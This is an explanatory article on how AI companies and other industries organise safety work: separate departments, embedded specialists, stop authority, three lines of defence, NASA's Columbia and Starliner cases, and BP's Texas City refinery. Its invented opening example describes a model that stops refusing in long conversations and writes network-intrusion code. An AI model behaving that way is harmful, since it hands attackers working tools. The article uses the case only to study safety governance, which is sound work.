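# How organisations build AI safety practice without a separate safety department

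## The structures compared, and why they are in dispute

How an AI company organises its safety work determines who can say that a model is not ready for release, and who that person reports to. The work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, building safeguards against misuse, and monitoring how customers use the models. Companies disagree about where to put the people who do this. Some put them in a separate department, others spread them across product teams, and Elon Musk's view at his company xAI is that safety is everyone's job. The spaceflight, oil and aviation industries had the same argument, usually after an accident, long before AI companies did.

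### One warning, four arrangements

In an invented example, a developer with 200 employees plans to release a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon a tester named Ana runs a last batch of very long conversations. In 9 of 50 runs, the model stops refusing after about forty messages and writes working code for breaking into a company network. The previous model did this in 1 of 50 runs. Ana is not sure the result is real, because the company changed its test software last week and the software may be at fault. A proper rerun takes three days.

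If the company has a *dedicated safety department*, a unit whose only job is safety, with its own head, staff and budget, Ana is one of its twelve members. She tells the head of safety, who is in the chief executive's office within the hour. Nobody who passes the warning along has a bonus that depends on Thursday. But the department received the finished model only on Monday, and nobody in it knows that an engineer cut a stage of the safety training in August to save time. The chief executive may still side with the head of product, who can point to waiting customers and a plausible theory about the test software, because the head of safety has a number but can't explain it.

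The same twelve people could instead be spread across six product and research teams. Each would be an *embedded practitioner*, a safety specialist who works day to day inside a product, research or operating team. In this arrangement, Ana heard about the August cut when it happened, and by Tuesday evening the engineer beside her has a partial fix. But she works for the product manager, who decides her pay rise and is responsible for the launch. If he decides the test software is to blame, the matter goes no further. Specialists in two other teams have noticed something similar in long conversations, but nobody is responsible for comparing what they have seen.

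A *small central team* costs less. A few specialists set standards, train and advise, while other teams do most of the safety work. The specialists rely on *champions*, product employees who take on safety duties part-time. Suppose there are three specialists and fifteen champions, including Ana, a software engineer who has half a day a week for safety. The central team's handbook tells her to report any jump of this size, but she also has her own code to finish by Thursday. The warning is most likely to be lost when she decides that it can wait until she has rerun the test. If she does report it, the three specialists must judge the case from a distance while following several other launches, and they can only advise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, which collects the views of twelve experts on "responsible AI" (RAI), warns that a central team without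 clear decision rights has responsibility but lacks authority.

Finally, the company may employ no specialists and make safety a *responsibility shared by all* 200 people. Ana posts her result in the launch channel, where 140 colleagues can read it. With luck, the engineer who made the August cut is among them and sees the connection in minutes. But she could at least as easily get a dozen worried replies and no decision. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When many people share a duty, each feels less of it and can reasonably assume that somebody better placed has already acted. Nobody chooses to ignore the result, but the launch goes ahead as planned because nobody decides to stop it.

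### Where people sit, whom they answer to, and who can stop a launch

Each of these arrangements combines three things that a company can set separately: where people sit, meaning the team they spend the day with; the *reporting line*, the chain of managers who set a person's priorities, pay and promotion; and *stop authority*, the recognised power to halt a launch, a training run or an operation on safety grounds. News that a company has "dissolved its safety team" can refer to a change in any of these, and it matters a good deal which one changed.

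An embedded specialist does not have to report to the product manager. Ana can sit with the product team every day while the head of safety hires her, reviews her work and decides her promotion. In the table, she stays with the product team and only the other two settings change.

| Who sets Ana's pay | Who can stop the launch | What happens to her result |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Product manager | One person with a launch to deliver decides whether anyone else hears of it |
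| Head of safety | Product manager | The head of safety hears on Tuesday evening and can argue for a delay |
| Head of safety | Head of safety | The launch waits for the rerun unless the chief executive overrules |
| Product manager | Any safety specialist | Ana can halt the launch, at some risk to her next promotion |

Organisations can easily claim that someone has stop authority, but the term is hard to define. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set a strict test, which is that a named person must be able to stop the model. Recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns does not count. They compare this to a rocket launch, where a controller polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown without anyone having to win an argument. The paper is a proposal and offers no evidence that its measures work, but its distinction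 between advising a stop and being able to impose one is useful. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that no laboratory has yet described who, outside the company, could stop anything, so those evaluators would have access but no authority to stop a model.

*Independence* is the degree to which safety staff's budget, pay and careers do not depend on the people whose work they check. It is a matter of degree because staff can depend on those people in several ways. For software that astronauts' lives depend on, NASA requires a separate team with separate managers and a separate budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all three for AI because, they argue, one is not enough. The invented company's safety department meets all three requirements with respect to the product manager, but none with respect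 to the chief executive, who appoints its head, sets its budget and also wants the launch.

### What embedding buys, and what separation buys

The best account of why this is hard comes from outside AI. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, US congressional staff asked David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people and organisations handle risk, how to design a safety organisation. Woods (2012) answers in *How to design a safety organization* that such a body must be independent enough to challenge senior managers, involved in everyday decisions such as readiness reviews and granting waivers, informed about how the work really gets done, and informative, so that its knowledge changes what the organisation does. He also says that these requirements conflict.

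The case for embedding is that it keeps safety specialists involved and informed. An embedded specialist learns of a change in August, when reversing it takes an afternoon, and can influence the design before there is anything to test. Woods observes that a place in senior management does not make up for losing this involvement, and can leave safety staff cut off from operations and busy with counts that nobody needs. He uses the phrase "cold water and an empty gun" for the resulting trap, in which safety staff raise questions that halt production but have little to offer when line managers ask what to do instead. Ana can suggest an alternative because there is a half-finished repair on the next desk.

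Another argument against a separate safety department is that everyone else can treat safety as that department's problem. *Improving safety culture*, a practical guide for industry, describes how responsibility moved from the safety officer to line managers, while the officer went from policeman to internal consultant, advising senior management. In *Safety and Organizational Design Factors*, Lauver and Trank compared survey answers from top managers at 54 US organisations with the injury reports those organisations had filed with the federal regulator, and report that decentralisation helps safety. This is evidence for decentralising, but injury reports mostly record mishaps involving a single worker. The psychologist James Reason argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that an unsafe culture is more likely to lie behind organisational accidents than individual ones. A dangerous model release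 would be an organisational accident, so a fall in injuries after decentralising would not show whether a firm had become less likely to have one.

The case for a separate safety department starts with incentives. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that the people who build a model often evaluate it during training. Because they want to ship, he says, they may play down a worrying result without realising it, though a separate team may test the model again before deployment. A separate department can also compare reports from different products, and in the invented company it would have brought together the three reports about long conversations. It offers a career that does not depend on the product manager. Woods, too, wants considerable separation, with money that does not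 pass through headquarters and safety leaders whom somebody outside the normal chain of command chooses and holds to account. He expects senior management to try to dominate the safety organisation from time to time, and thinks the design should assume it. His reason is that spending on safety matters most when the organisation can least afford it.

Embedding mainly addresses what safety staff know, while separation mainly addresses what happens to them when they disagree. A company needs both, so a mixture makes sense. On the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, 11 of the 12 experts wanted responsible AI to be both centralised and decentralised. That is easy to agree on, but it does not settle who prevails in a decision like Ana's. Most of the panel also had in mind companies that use AI, where few decisions resemble hers.

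Woods takes the argument a little further with an analogy to fisheries. Each manager under deadline gains by using a little more of the safety margin, just as each boat gains by taking more fish until the stock collapses. Elinor Ostrom, whose research Woods draws on, found that the usual remedy, a higher authority that commands restraint, works poorly, and that several centres with overlapping authority can manage a shared resource well. Woods takes this to favour a safety organisation that overlaps with line management and sometimes disagrees with it. The analogy is suggestive, but fishing communities had trust and shared norms, and a company in a race to release may have less of either.

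### The three lines of defence

Banks have a standard way of dividing this work, called the *three lines of defence*. Operating teams own the risks they create and manage them day to day. A second function, usually risk management and compliance, supports and challenges those teams. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board. The scheme dates from around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

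*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three lines of defense model to an AI developer. In the first line, responsibility for risk would begin with the researchers who lead individual projects, and above them would be the executive in charge of research or product. Schuett prefers a single executive because having two would dilute the responsibility. A chief risk officer would run the second line together with the legal and compliance staff. A chief audit executive would head the third and report to the board's audit committee. Schuett writes that technical safety, ethics and governance staff, whom AI companies call their safety team, could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. On balance, he would not give them the job. Much of what the industry disputes about safety teams therefore has no settled place in the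 scheme.

Bankers and auditors also disagree about how independent the second line is. In the auditors' version that Schuett uses, risk management belongs to management. Guidance for banks from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) counts risk management and compliance among the "control functions", whose responsibility is independent from management. In an AI company, this difference determines whether the head of safety is one of the chief executive's subordinates or someone the chief executive cannot simply overrule.

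Nobody really knows whether the scheme works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no good study showing that it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, but it includes studies such as a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, which recorded how far managers *perceived* risk to have fallen. Critics add that layers of checking bring back diffusion of responsibility. Schuett quotes two who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, warns in its *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that half-way lines, with names such as "1.5" or "1B", can dilute or fragment responsibility. An embedded specialist with a central boss looks a lot like line 1.5. That does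 not rule the arrangement out, but somebody has to write down which decisions are the specialist's.

Schuett's firmer recommendation is internal audit, meaning a unit that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they would like to hear. An auditor tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's account of how large the risks are. The auditor could also take reports from whistleblowers and check whether a company keeps the promises in its own safety policy. That check is worth doing because a pause is so costly that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, that management can capture it, and that few people know both auditing and AI. When he revised the paper in 2024, no frontier developer (a company building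 the most capable models) seemed to have such a unit.

Pressure to create an internal audit function has grown. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare what an internal auditor might examine. Audits of the model itself show danger most directly but become outdated quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance, which cover release gates, escalation routes and powers to override, cost less and stay useful for longer.

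None of this would help Ana by Thursday, because internal audit has no authority to stop a launch. Critics in other industries also complain that it comes too late. But an auditor could have asked in the spring what happens to a bad result that arrives two days before a launch, and reported to the board that the company had no answer.

Published policies suggest that many companies would struggle with that question. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI scored the safety policies of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, which covers decision-making roles, internal oversight and audit, the median score was 20 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 49 per cent, for a policy it has since replaced, and Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had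 published on each point would reach 75 per cent, so most companies have not adopted ideas that are already available, at least in writing. SaferAI assessed only the written policies, so a developer with sound habits and a thin document would score badly.

### Five facts to establish

Titles and organisation charts are poor guides to any of this, so a comparison of real organisations has to establish the same five facts for each:

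- who does the safety work;
- whom they report to;
- who funds them;
- who can stop a launch or a run;
- how anyone knows whether the arrangement works.

The last is the hardest. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the power to stop work is unproven until someone has used or tested it. They also distrust a simple count of stops, since a high count may reflect either vigilant checkers or careless earlier work. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after somebody objected.

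Companies more often point to their culture. *Safety culture* means the shared habits and beliefs that decide how people act when safety conflicts with other goals. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, remarked that few things are so sought after and so little understood. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins holds that structure creates culture. If he is right, the other four facts matter even more. The usual measure is a *safety climate survey*, a staff questionnaire that records perceptions at one moment and captures culture only in part. For example, nine in ten of the invented company's employees might have said in the spring that they would feel free to delay a launch, but they would have been answering when no launch was two days away.

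## NASA: a safety office that depended on the programme it checked

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing its seven astronauts. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. NASA had a dedicated safety department, whose head was one of the agency's most senior officials. He heard during the flight that engineers might want pictures of the wing. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

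### The office NASA built after Challenger

NASA created its safety office in response to an earlier accident, in which the shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986. A presidential commission found that NASA's safety system had been "silent". Safety staff had taken no part in critical discussions, and managers had asked a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The commission recommended a headquarters safety office that was independent of the programmes and had direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. Its head would report to the NASA administrator.

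NASA created the office but, as the Board noted, did not give it direct authority. Each spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. The shuttle programme provided most of the money for safety work on the shuttle, so the managers under review largely decided how much review to pay for. The programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA handed part of the safety oversight to contractors. Safety staff had few engineers of their own and relied on analyses by the people they were checking, and anyone who objected in a meeting faced colleagues with more data.

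NASA officials told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Board replied that this "did not reflect reality", and that shuttle safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

### How falling foam became an accepted risk

NASA originally required that the fuel tank shed no debris. But debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and because every shuttle came back, managers gradually came to see the damage as a repair job. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people see a departure from the design so often that they stop treating it as a warning.

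In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis's tank and hit one of the boosters. The foam was from the bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that hold the orbiter's nose to the tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", as the agency had done with every earlier loss it knew of from that spot. Programme managers instead classed it as an "action", a milder label, and asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. The deadline for that work slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

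The safety office had a chance to object on 31 October, at the review before the first of those flights. It presented an estimate that the same area had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its foam. The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The count started after three earlier losses and included flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. The Board had all the launch images searched again, which revealed two more losses and put the rate at about one flight in ten.

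At that review, the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, did question the claim in the tank project's slides that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue. The meeting then changed the label to "accepted risk", and he asked for a fresh assessment of the hazard. But the flight went ahead on schedule with an unchanged tank, and a few months later managers were again treating the two labels as if they meant the same thing.

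### The countdown to Node 2

This leniency was partly due to schedule pressure. NASA had committed to launching Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. Meeting the date meant flying ten missions in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. In the administrator's monthly briefings, more than half of the slides typically covered the number of spare days left in the schedule before the Node 2 launch.

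By December 2002 the schedule had no margin left. Managers had planned work over the holidays, approved a third shift and cut back some tests. Their summary put the most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but kept the target at 19 February. Senior managers firmly denied to the Board that the pressure had been excessive, but the workforce said it had been, and the Board agreed with the workforce. It was more cautious about the effect on Columbia, concluding that the target date "may well have" influenced how managers handled the foam.

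### Three requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing, but none of their cameras showed the damage. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting pictures of the orbiter in space, which the military could take.

Meanwhile, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, tried to calculate the damage. Their software, Crater, predicted that the foam had gone all the way through the heat tiles. But engineers had only tested Crater on fragments about 400 times smaller, and it overstated the damage from those, so the team discounted the result. Their assessment then depended heavily on exactly where the foam had hit. On 21 January a contractor's manager made a second request for pictures on the team's behalf. The team's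 NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, made a third that afternoon in an email to his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. On the morning of 22 January she learned that Hale and another manager, Lambert Austin, had approached the Defense Department about pictures. By the Board's reconstruction, she probably then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and each said no, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which did want them. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m., within ninety minutes of when it was made.

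According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. She also worried that turning the orbiter would interrupt the crew's experiments. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures were, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. Ham also had a leading role in the next launch, due in about a month, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. The day before, she had described the October rationale for flying as "lousy".

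Safety staff knew about the request. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised it with O'Connor and with Mark Erminger of the Johnson Space Center's safety office. Erminger said he had been told the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for something within past experience. O'Connor said he would defer to shuttle management. Neither tried to get the pictures. Safety representatives also attended the engineers' and managers' meetings, but they said very little, and the engineers did not go through them to take a complaint higher.

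That afternoon Austin, who was responsible for shuttle systems integration, warned Ham in writing that nobody could rule out a catastrophe from debris damage. This warning came from an engineering manager, not from the safety department. Rocha wrote a protest citing NASA's posters, which read "If it's not safe, say so", but he did not send it.

Money explains only part of this. Local safety staff depended on the shuttle programme, but O'Connor worked at headquarters, had direct access to the administrator and did not owe his job to the programme, so he could have insisted. Most of what he knew about the strike, though, came from people who had already decided it was harmless. He was fairly independent but neither involved nor informed, in the terms David Woods set out after the accident. A larger budget would have helped mainly if he had spent it on engineers who could do their own analysis.

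Ham may also have been wrong that nothing could be done. At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether Atlantis could have rescued the crew. A rescue might have been possible, at considerable risk, if managers had discovered the damage early in the flight.

### What the Navy did differently

The Board also compared the shuttle programme with institutions that put reliability ahead of cost and schedule, and concluded that the programme fell short of them. Two of its examples came from the US Navy.

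The first was SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It covers only what keeps water out of the hull and lets a flooding submarine return to the surface. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides which exceptions are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among the options that authority has approved. Another group checks that the shipyard met the requirements.

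Certification requires the shipyard to produce test results, inspection records and proof of what each critical part is made of, and a part without records does not count as sound. Auditors examine both individual submarines and the yards that build and repair them. The shuttle would have had trouble meeting this standard of evidence, because managers had no engineering analysis of why its foam came off, only a record of earlier flights that had survived the foam loss.

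The second example, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from design to disposal. It keeps technical requirements under central control and insists that staff air minority opinions. Its director serves for eight years, longer than many of the people who might press for faster decisions. But it is a poor model for a dedicated safety department. Admiral Frank Bowman, then its director, told Congress later in 2003 that safety there was part of everyone's mainstream work and did not belong to a segregated department.

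The two Navy programmes therefore differ on whether to have separate safety checkers, but both give strong technical authority to people who are not trying to meet a delivery date. The Navy had not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine by the time of the Columbia inquiry, but that impressive record does not show which of these features mattered most. Navy yards also build many similar submarines, while each shuttle flight was closer to an experiment.

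### Technical authority and a small team of engineers

The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the accident's organisational cause was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International. The Board wanted an independent technical authority to control requirements and exceptions, with funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have the direct authority that NASA had withheld after Challenger. But only 15 of the Board's 29 recommendations were conditions for flying again, and these largely concerned the physical cause. Most of the organisational ones were "continuing to fly" recommendations, according to the summary reprinted by Spaceflight Now. NASA had to plan the main organisational changes before the next launch, but not complete them.

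NASA first gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who issued personal warrants to senior engineers. Each warrant holder had the final word on one system or discipline. Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, and within about a year NASA had moved the authority into the engineering organisations at its centres. An engineer now works alongside a project but answers to the centre's engineering management, and the project does not pay for the position. Parallel authorities cover safety and crew health. If an engineer and a project manager cannot agree, they can take the dispute up both management chains as far as the administrator.

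This arrangement embeds practitioners in a team but has them report to someone outside it. BP later tried a different form of it. The drawback at NASA was that it put centre directors back in the reporting chain, and the old safety organisations had reported to them too. Centre directors are separate from the shuttle programme, but they still want their centres to win and keep work.

The other remedy, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, partly corrects the lack of engineers. NASA founded it in 2003 at its Langley centre in Virginia. It has a core staff of a few dozen and its own budget, and it borrows specialists from other centres, companies and universities for each investigation. Programmes and individual employees with concerns can ask it for help. The first director, Ralph Roe, had run the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight and had been one of the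 managers with little concern about the foam. NASA has few people who know its spacecraft well and have never worked for a programme.

One of the center's best-known investigations began in 2010, when the US road safety regulator asked NASA to help find out why some Toyota drivers had reported sudden acceleration. The center's engineers examined the throttle electronics and software. In 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that would explain the acceleration, but could not prove that no such fault existed. The case is a good example of borrowing experts, since NASA had no permanent department for cars. But no NASA programme's launch depended on the answer, so the case is weak evidence that the center can resist pressure from a programme. The center gives advice and has no authority of its own to stop a launch.

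Vaughan, who wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, had doubts about how much had changed. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she warned that NASA still faced economic strain and schedule pressure, which neither remedy did much to address.

### Starliner

In June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station on the first crewed test of Starliner, a capsule Boeing had built under contract to NASA. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Engineers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely come home in it.

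NASA appointed an investigation team in February 2025 and published its findings a year later, with parts blacked out at Boeing's request. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators found that NASA had accepted the risk of further failures on the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. This resembles how NASA had treated the foam. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said that earlier inquiries had often stopped short of the real cause or accepted a fault as "an unexplained anomaly".

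NASA needed technical knowledge to use its technical authority well, but it had bought Starliner under a hands-off contract. Aerospace America reported that investigators concluded this had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule confidently. NASA also wanted a second company besides SpaceX able to carry astronauts, and has conceded that it let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. The team was again under schedule pressure, with a launch date less than six months away for 41 months of the five years before the flight.

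The 66 interviews behind the findings on management suggest that people did object but found it hard. One interviewee compared arguing an unpopular position to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Challenger commission had criticised NASA for the same reversal in 1986.

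Even so, the objectors got further than Rocha had. Their argument went on for weeks and reached the decision-makers, and in September NASA brought Starliner back empty. During the descent another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, leaving a single working backup for that direction of control. If that had also failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. It is difficult to tell from the published findings how much credit technical authority deserves for the decision, partly because interviews after the event are better at recording how people felt about a dispute than at showing which part of the organisation settled it.

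In December 2025 NASA's outside advisers on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticised the agency for not declaring the Starliner failure a mishap or a close call while the capsule was still in orbit. Congress created the panel in 1968 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, according to New Space Economy's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The panel's chair, Susan Helms, explained in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that a declaration guarantees an investigation independent of the teams involved. Another member, Charlie Precourt, said an early declaration would have greatly improved communication about who was deciding on the crew's return. Without one, the people running the flight had to work this out as they went.

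NASA made the declaration in February 2026, about twenty months after the thrusters failed, and put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. In its annual report, published the same month, the panel urged NASA to oversee commercial spacecraft more closely, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel also listed technical authority, the workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA's own announcement.

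## BP: safety staff in the business units who answer to the centre

The oil company BP has organised its safety work in three ways since it merged with the American company Amoco in 1999. It first left safety largely to the managers of individual refineries and oilfields. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, it built up a central function that wrote standards and audited the sites. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, BP placed safety specialists in the businesses but had them report to a central head, an arrangement that resembles NASA's technical authority.

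### A refinery judged mainly on cost

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. Shortly after one o'clock, the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid in a tower that held 158 feet. The tower overflowed into an old vent stack that had no flare to burn the liquid. The liquid shot into the air and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. Most of the people killed or hurt had no need to be nearby during a start-up, but BP had put occupied trailers close to the unit and nobody had cleared the area.

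The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) examines BP's organisation as well as events in the control room. Before merging with BP, Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice-president. *Process safety* means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, as opposed to the falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. BP saved money by dismantling the group after the merger, and left voluntary committees to share good practice between refineries.

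At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators handled process safety and oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant every year. From 2001 to 2004 the team belonged to a group that also served BP's neighbouring chemical plants, and it had no direct line to the head of the refinery. He had wide freedom to run the site as long as he delivered the results in his performance contract. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight in such contracts, while health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20 per cent.

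Safety spending came out of the same site budget that head office was trying to cut. BP's "Golden Rules" required everyone to stop unsafe work, but consultants who interviewed staff in late 2004 heard many stories of leaders leaving known dangers in place because "the unit cannot come down now".

### Two rounds of 25 per cent

In 1999 BP's chief executive, John Browne, told the merged company to cut its business units' cash costs by at least 25 per cent within about two years. One refinery head considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery reduced its fixed costs by 23 per cent in a year, partly by cutting inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills.

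In 2002 a new site director found the equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which warned of a possible major accident after more than 80 leaks in two years. A follow-up study attributed the problems to a decade of falling maintenance spending. That same month the head of refining told site leaders that the business was in financial "crisis mode". Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns. By late 2004 the refinery had had three deaths that year, and its profits were at a record. BP's refining leaders then asked for a further 25 per cent cut to the following year's budget. The site's leader argued against it and got less than half of the money restored.

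His safety staff warned in their plan for 2005 that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. The plan was dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion.

The Chemical Safety Board connected the cuts to the accident through operator training, control-room staffing, broken instruments and repeated decisions not to replace the vent stack with a flare. BP's spokesman disagreed, saying that the company's own inquiry had not found budget decisions to be a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. Nobody can show that a particular saving made the tower overflow. The investigators' best evidence is BP's own 2002 analysis, which "clearly linked" the refinery's poor condition to the spending cuts well before there was any lawsuit over the accident.

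### Why managers trusted the injury rate

BP's executives watched safety figures closely, but the wrong ones. Their main figure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. Most of these come from everyday accidents. Explosions are so rare that a site can become much more likely to have one while its injury rate improves.

Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 recordable injuries a year and a one-in-fifty annual chance of an explosion. Managers teach people to lift and drive more carefully, which halves the injuries to 10. They also postpone pipe inspections, which doubles the chance of an explosion to one in twenty-five. Anyone judging safety by the injury rate would think the refinery had become safer, and there is still a 96 per cent chance that the year will end without an explosion to show they were wrong.

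The official rate also leaves out deaths. In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall, Texas City reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. That rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme, where safety counted for 10 per cent and cost for 50.

Better measures existed, but they affected nobody's pay. The refinery tracked the share of its promised process safety repairs and improvements that it finished on time. This fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the process safety manager said the decline had begun when BP dropped the measure from the bonus formula. Over the same period, yearly leaks rose from 399 to 607. In 2004 the manager had co-written an article about three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which warned that days off work were a poor guide to process safety, but he was too far down the organisation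 to change what BP's executives measured.

The consultants who had interviewed staff also surveyed 1,080 of them, and reported in January 2005 that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. BP's senior refining executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because the injury rate was improving.

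### What the Baker Panel's survey found

During its own investigation, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its 11 members included Admiral Frank Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors. The panel covered all five of BP's American refineries, and its terms of reference excluded assigning blame for the explosion.

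The panel found many people at BP with some responsibility for process safety, but no senior leader who worked on it full time for the refineries. It described these people as "a number of weak process safety voices". The panel wrote that it lacked the information to decide whether BP had deliberately skimped on safety, although press reports such as CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) said it had found no evidence of this.

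In May 2006 the panel surveyed the workforce at all five sites, and 72 per cent replied (7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors). The anonymous questionnaire contained 65 statements about reporting, supervision, equipment, training, workers' power to act and how much managers valued safety. People could agree, tend to agree, disagree, tend to disagree or say they did not know. One statement was "In my work group, process safety concerns are secondary to achieving production goals." The table shows the percentage in each group who agreed or tended to agree.

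| | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 21 | 13 | 33 | 42 | 20 |
| Maintenance technicians | 49 | 41 | 37 | 56 | 23 |
| Contractors | 41 | 41 | 46 | 60 | 39 |
| Operations managers | 15 | 17 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Full-time health, safety, security and environment staff | 3 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 8 |

At Texas City, a third of the operators thought production came first, but only 7 per cent of the managers above them did. The gap was even wider at Toledo. At Cherry Point, which the panel considered the most open of the five, managers were slightly more likely than operators to think so. The safety specialists' answers were mostly closer to the managers' than to the operators', so an executive who asked only the safety department would have been reassured.

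The Baker Panel thought any unfavourable survey score above 25 per cent deserved particular attention. By that standard, contractors' answers were worrying at every refinery and maintenance technicians' answers at four of the five. But the survey recorded perceptions, which may or may not predict accidents. Texas City's workers also answered fourteen months after an explosion there killed 15 people, and there was no earlier survey for comparison.

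The panel also could not say whether other companies would have scored better, because it had written the questionnaire itself. It published the survey so that others could use it. Two years later, Rodriguez and colleagues questioned 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, and they reported in *The impact of the BP Baker Report* (2011) that few others had used it.

### From Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

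BP had begun to change before the panel reported. By the end of 2006 it had a central Safety and Operations function with its own auditors, new standards for maintaining equipment, and rules on where to put trailers. Each refinery had an engineering authority, the only person who could approve departures from BP's technical practices. All five refineries had made completing process safety actions part of their bonus schemes. The Independent reported that BP agreed to adopt all ten of the panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years. Browne left in 2007, and his successor, Tony Hayward, made safe operations one of his main promises.

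These were substantial changes, but site and project managers still ran their own operations. And the panel's recommendations were about refineries, but BP's next disaster happened in its drilling business.

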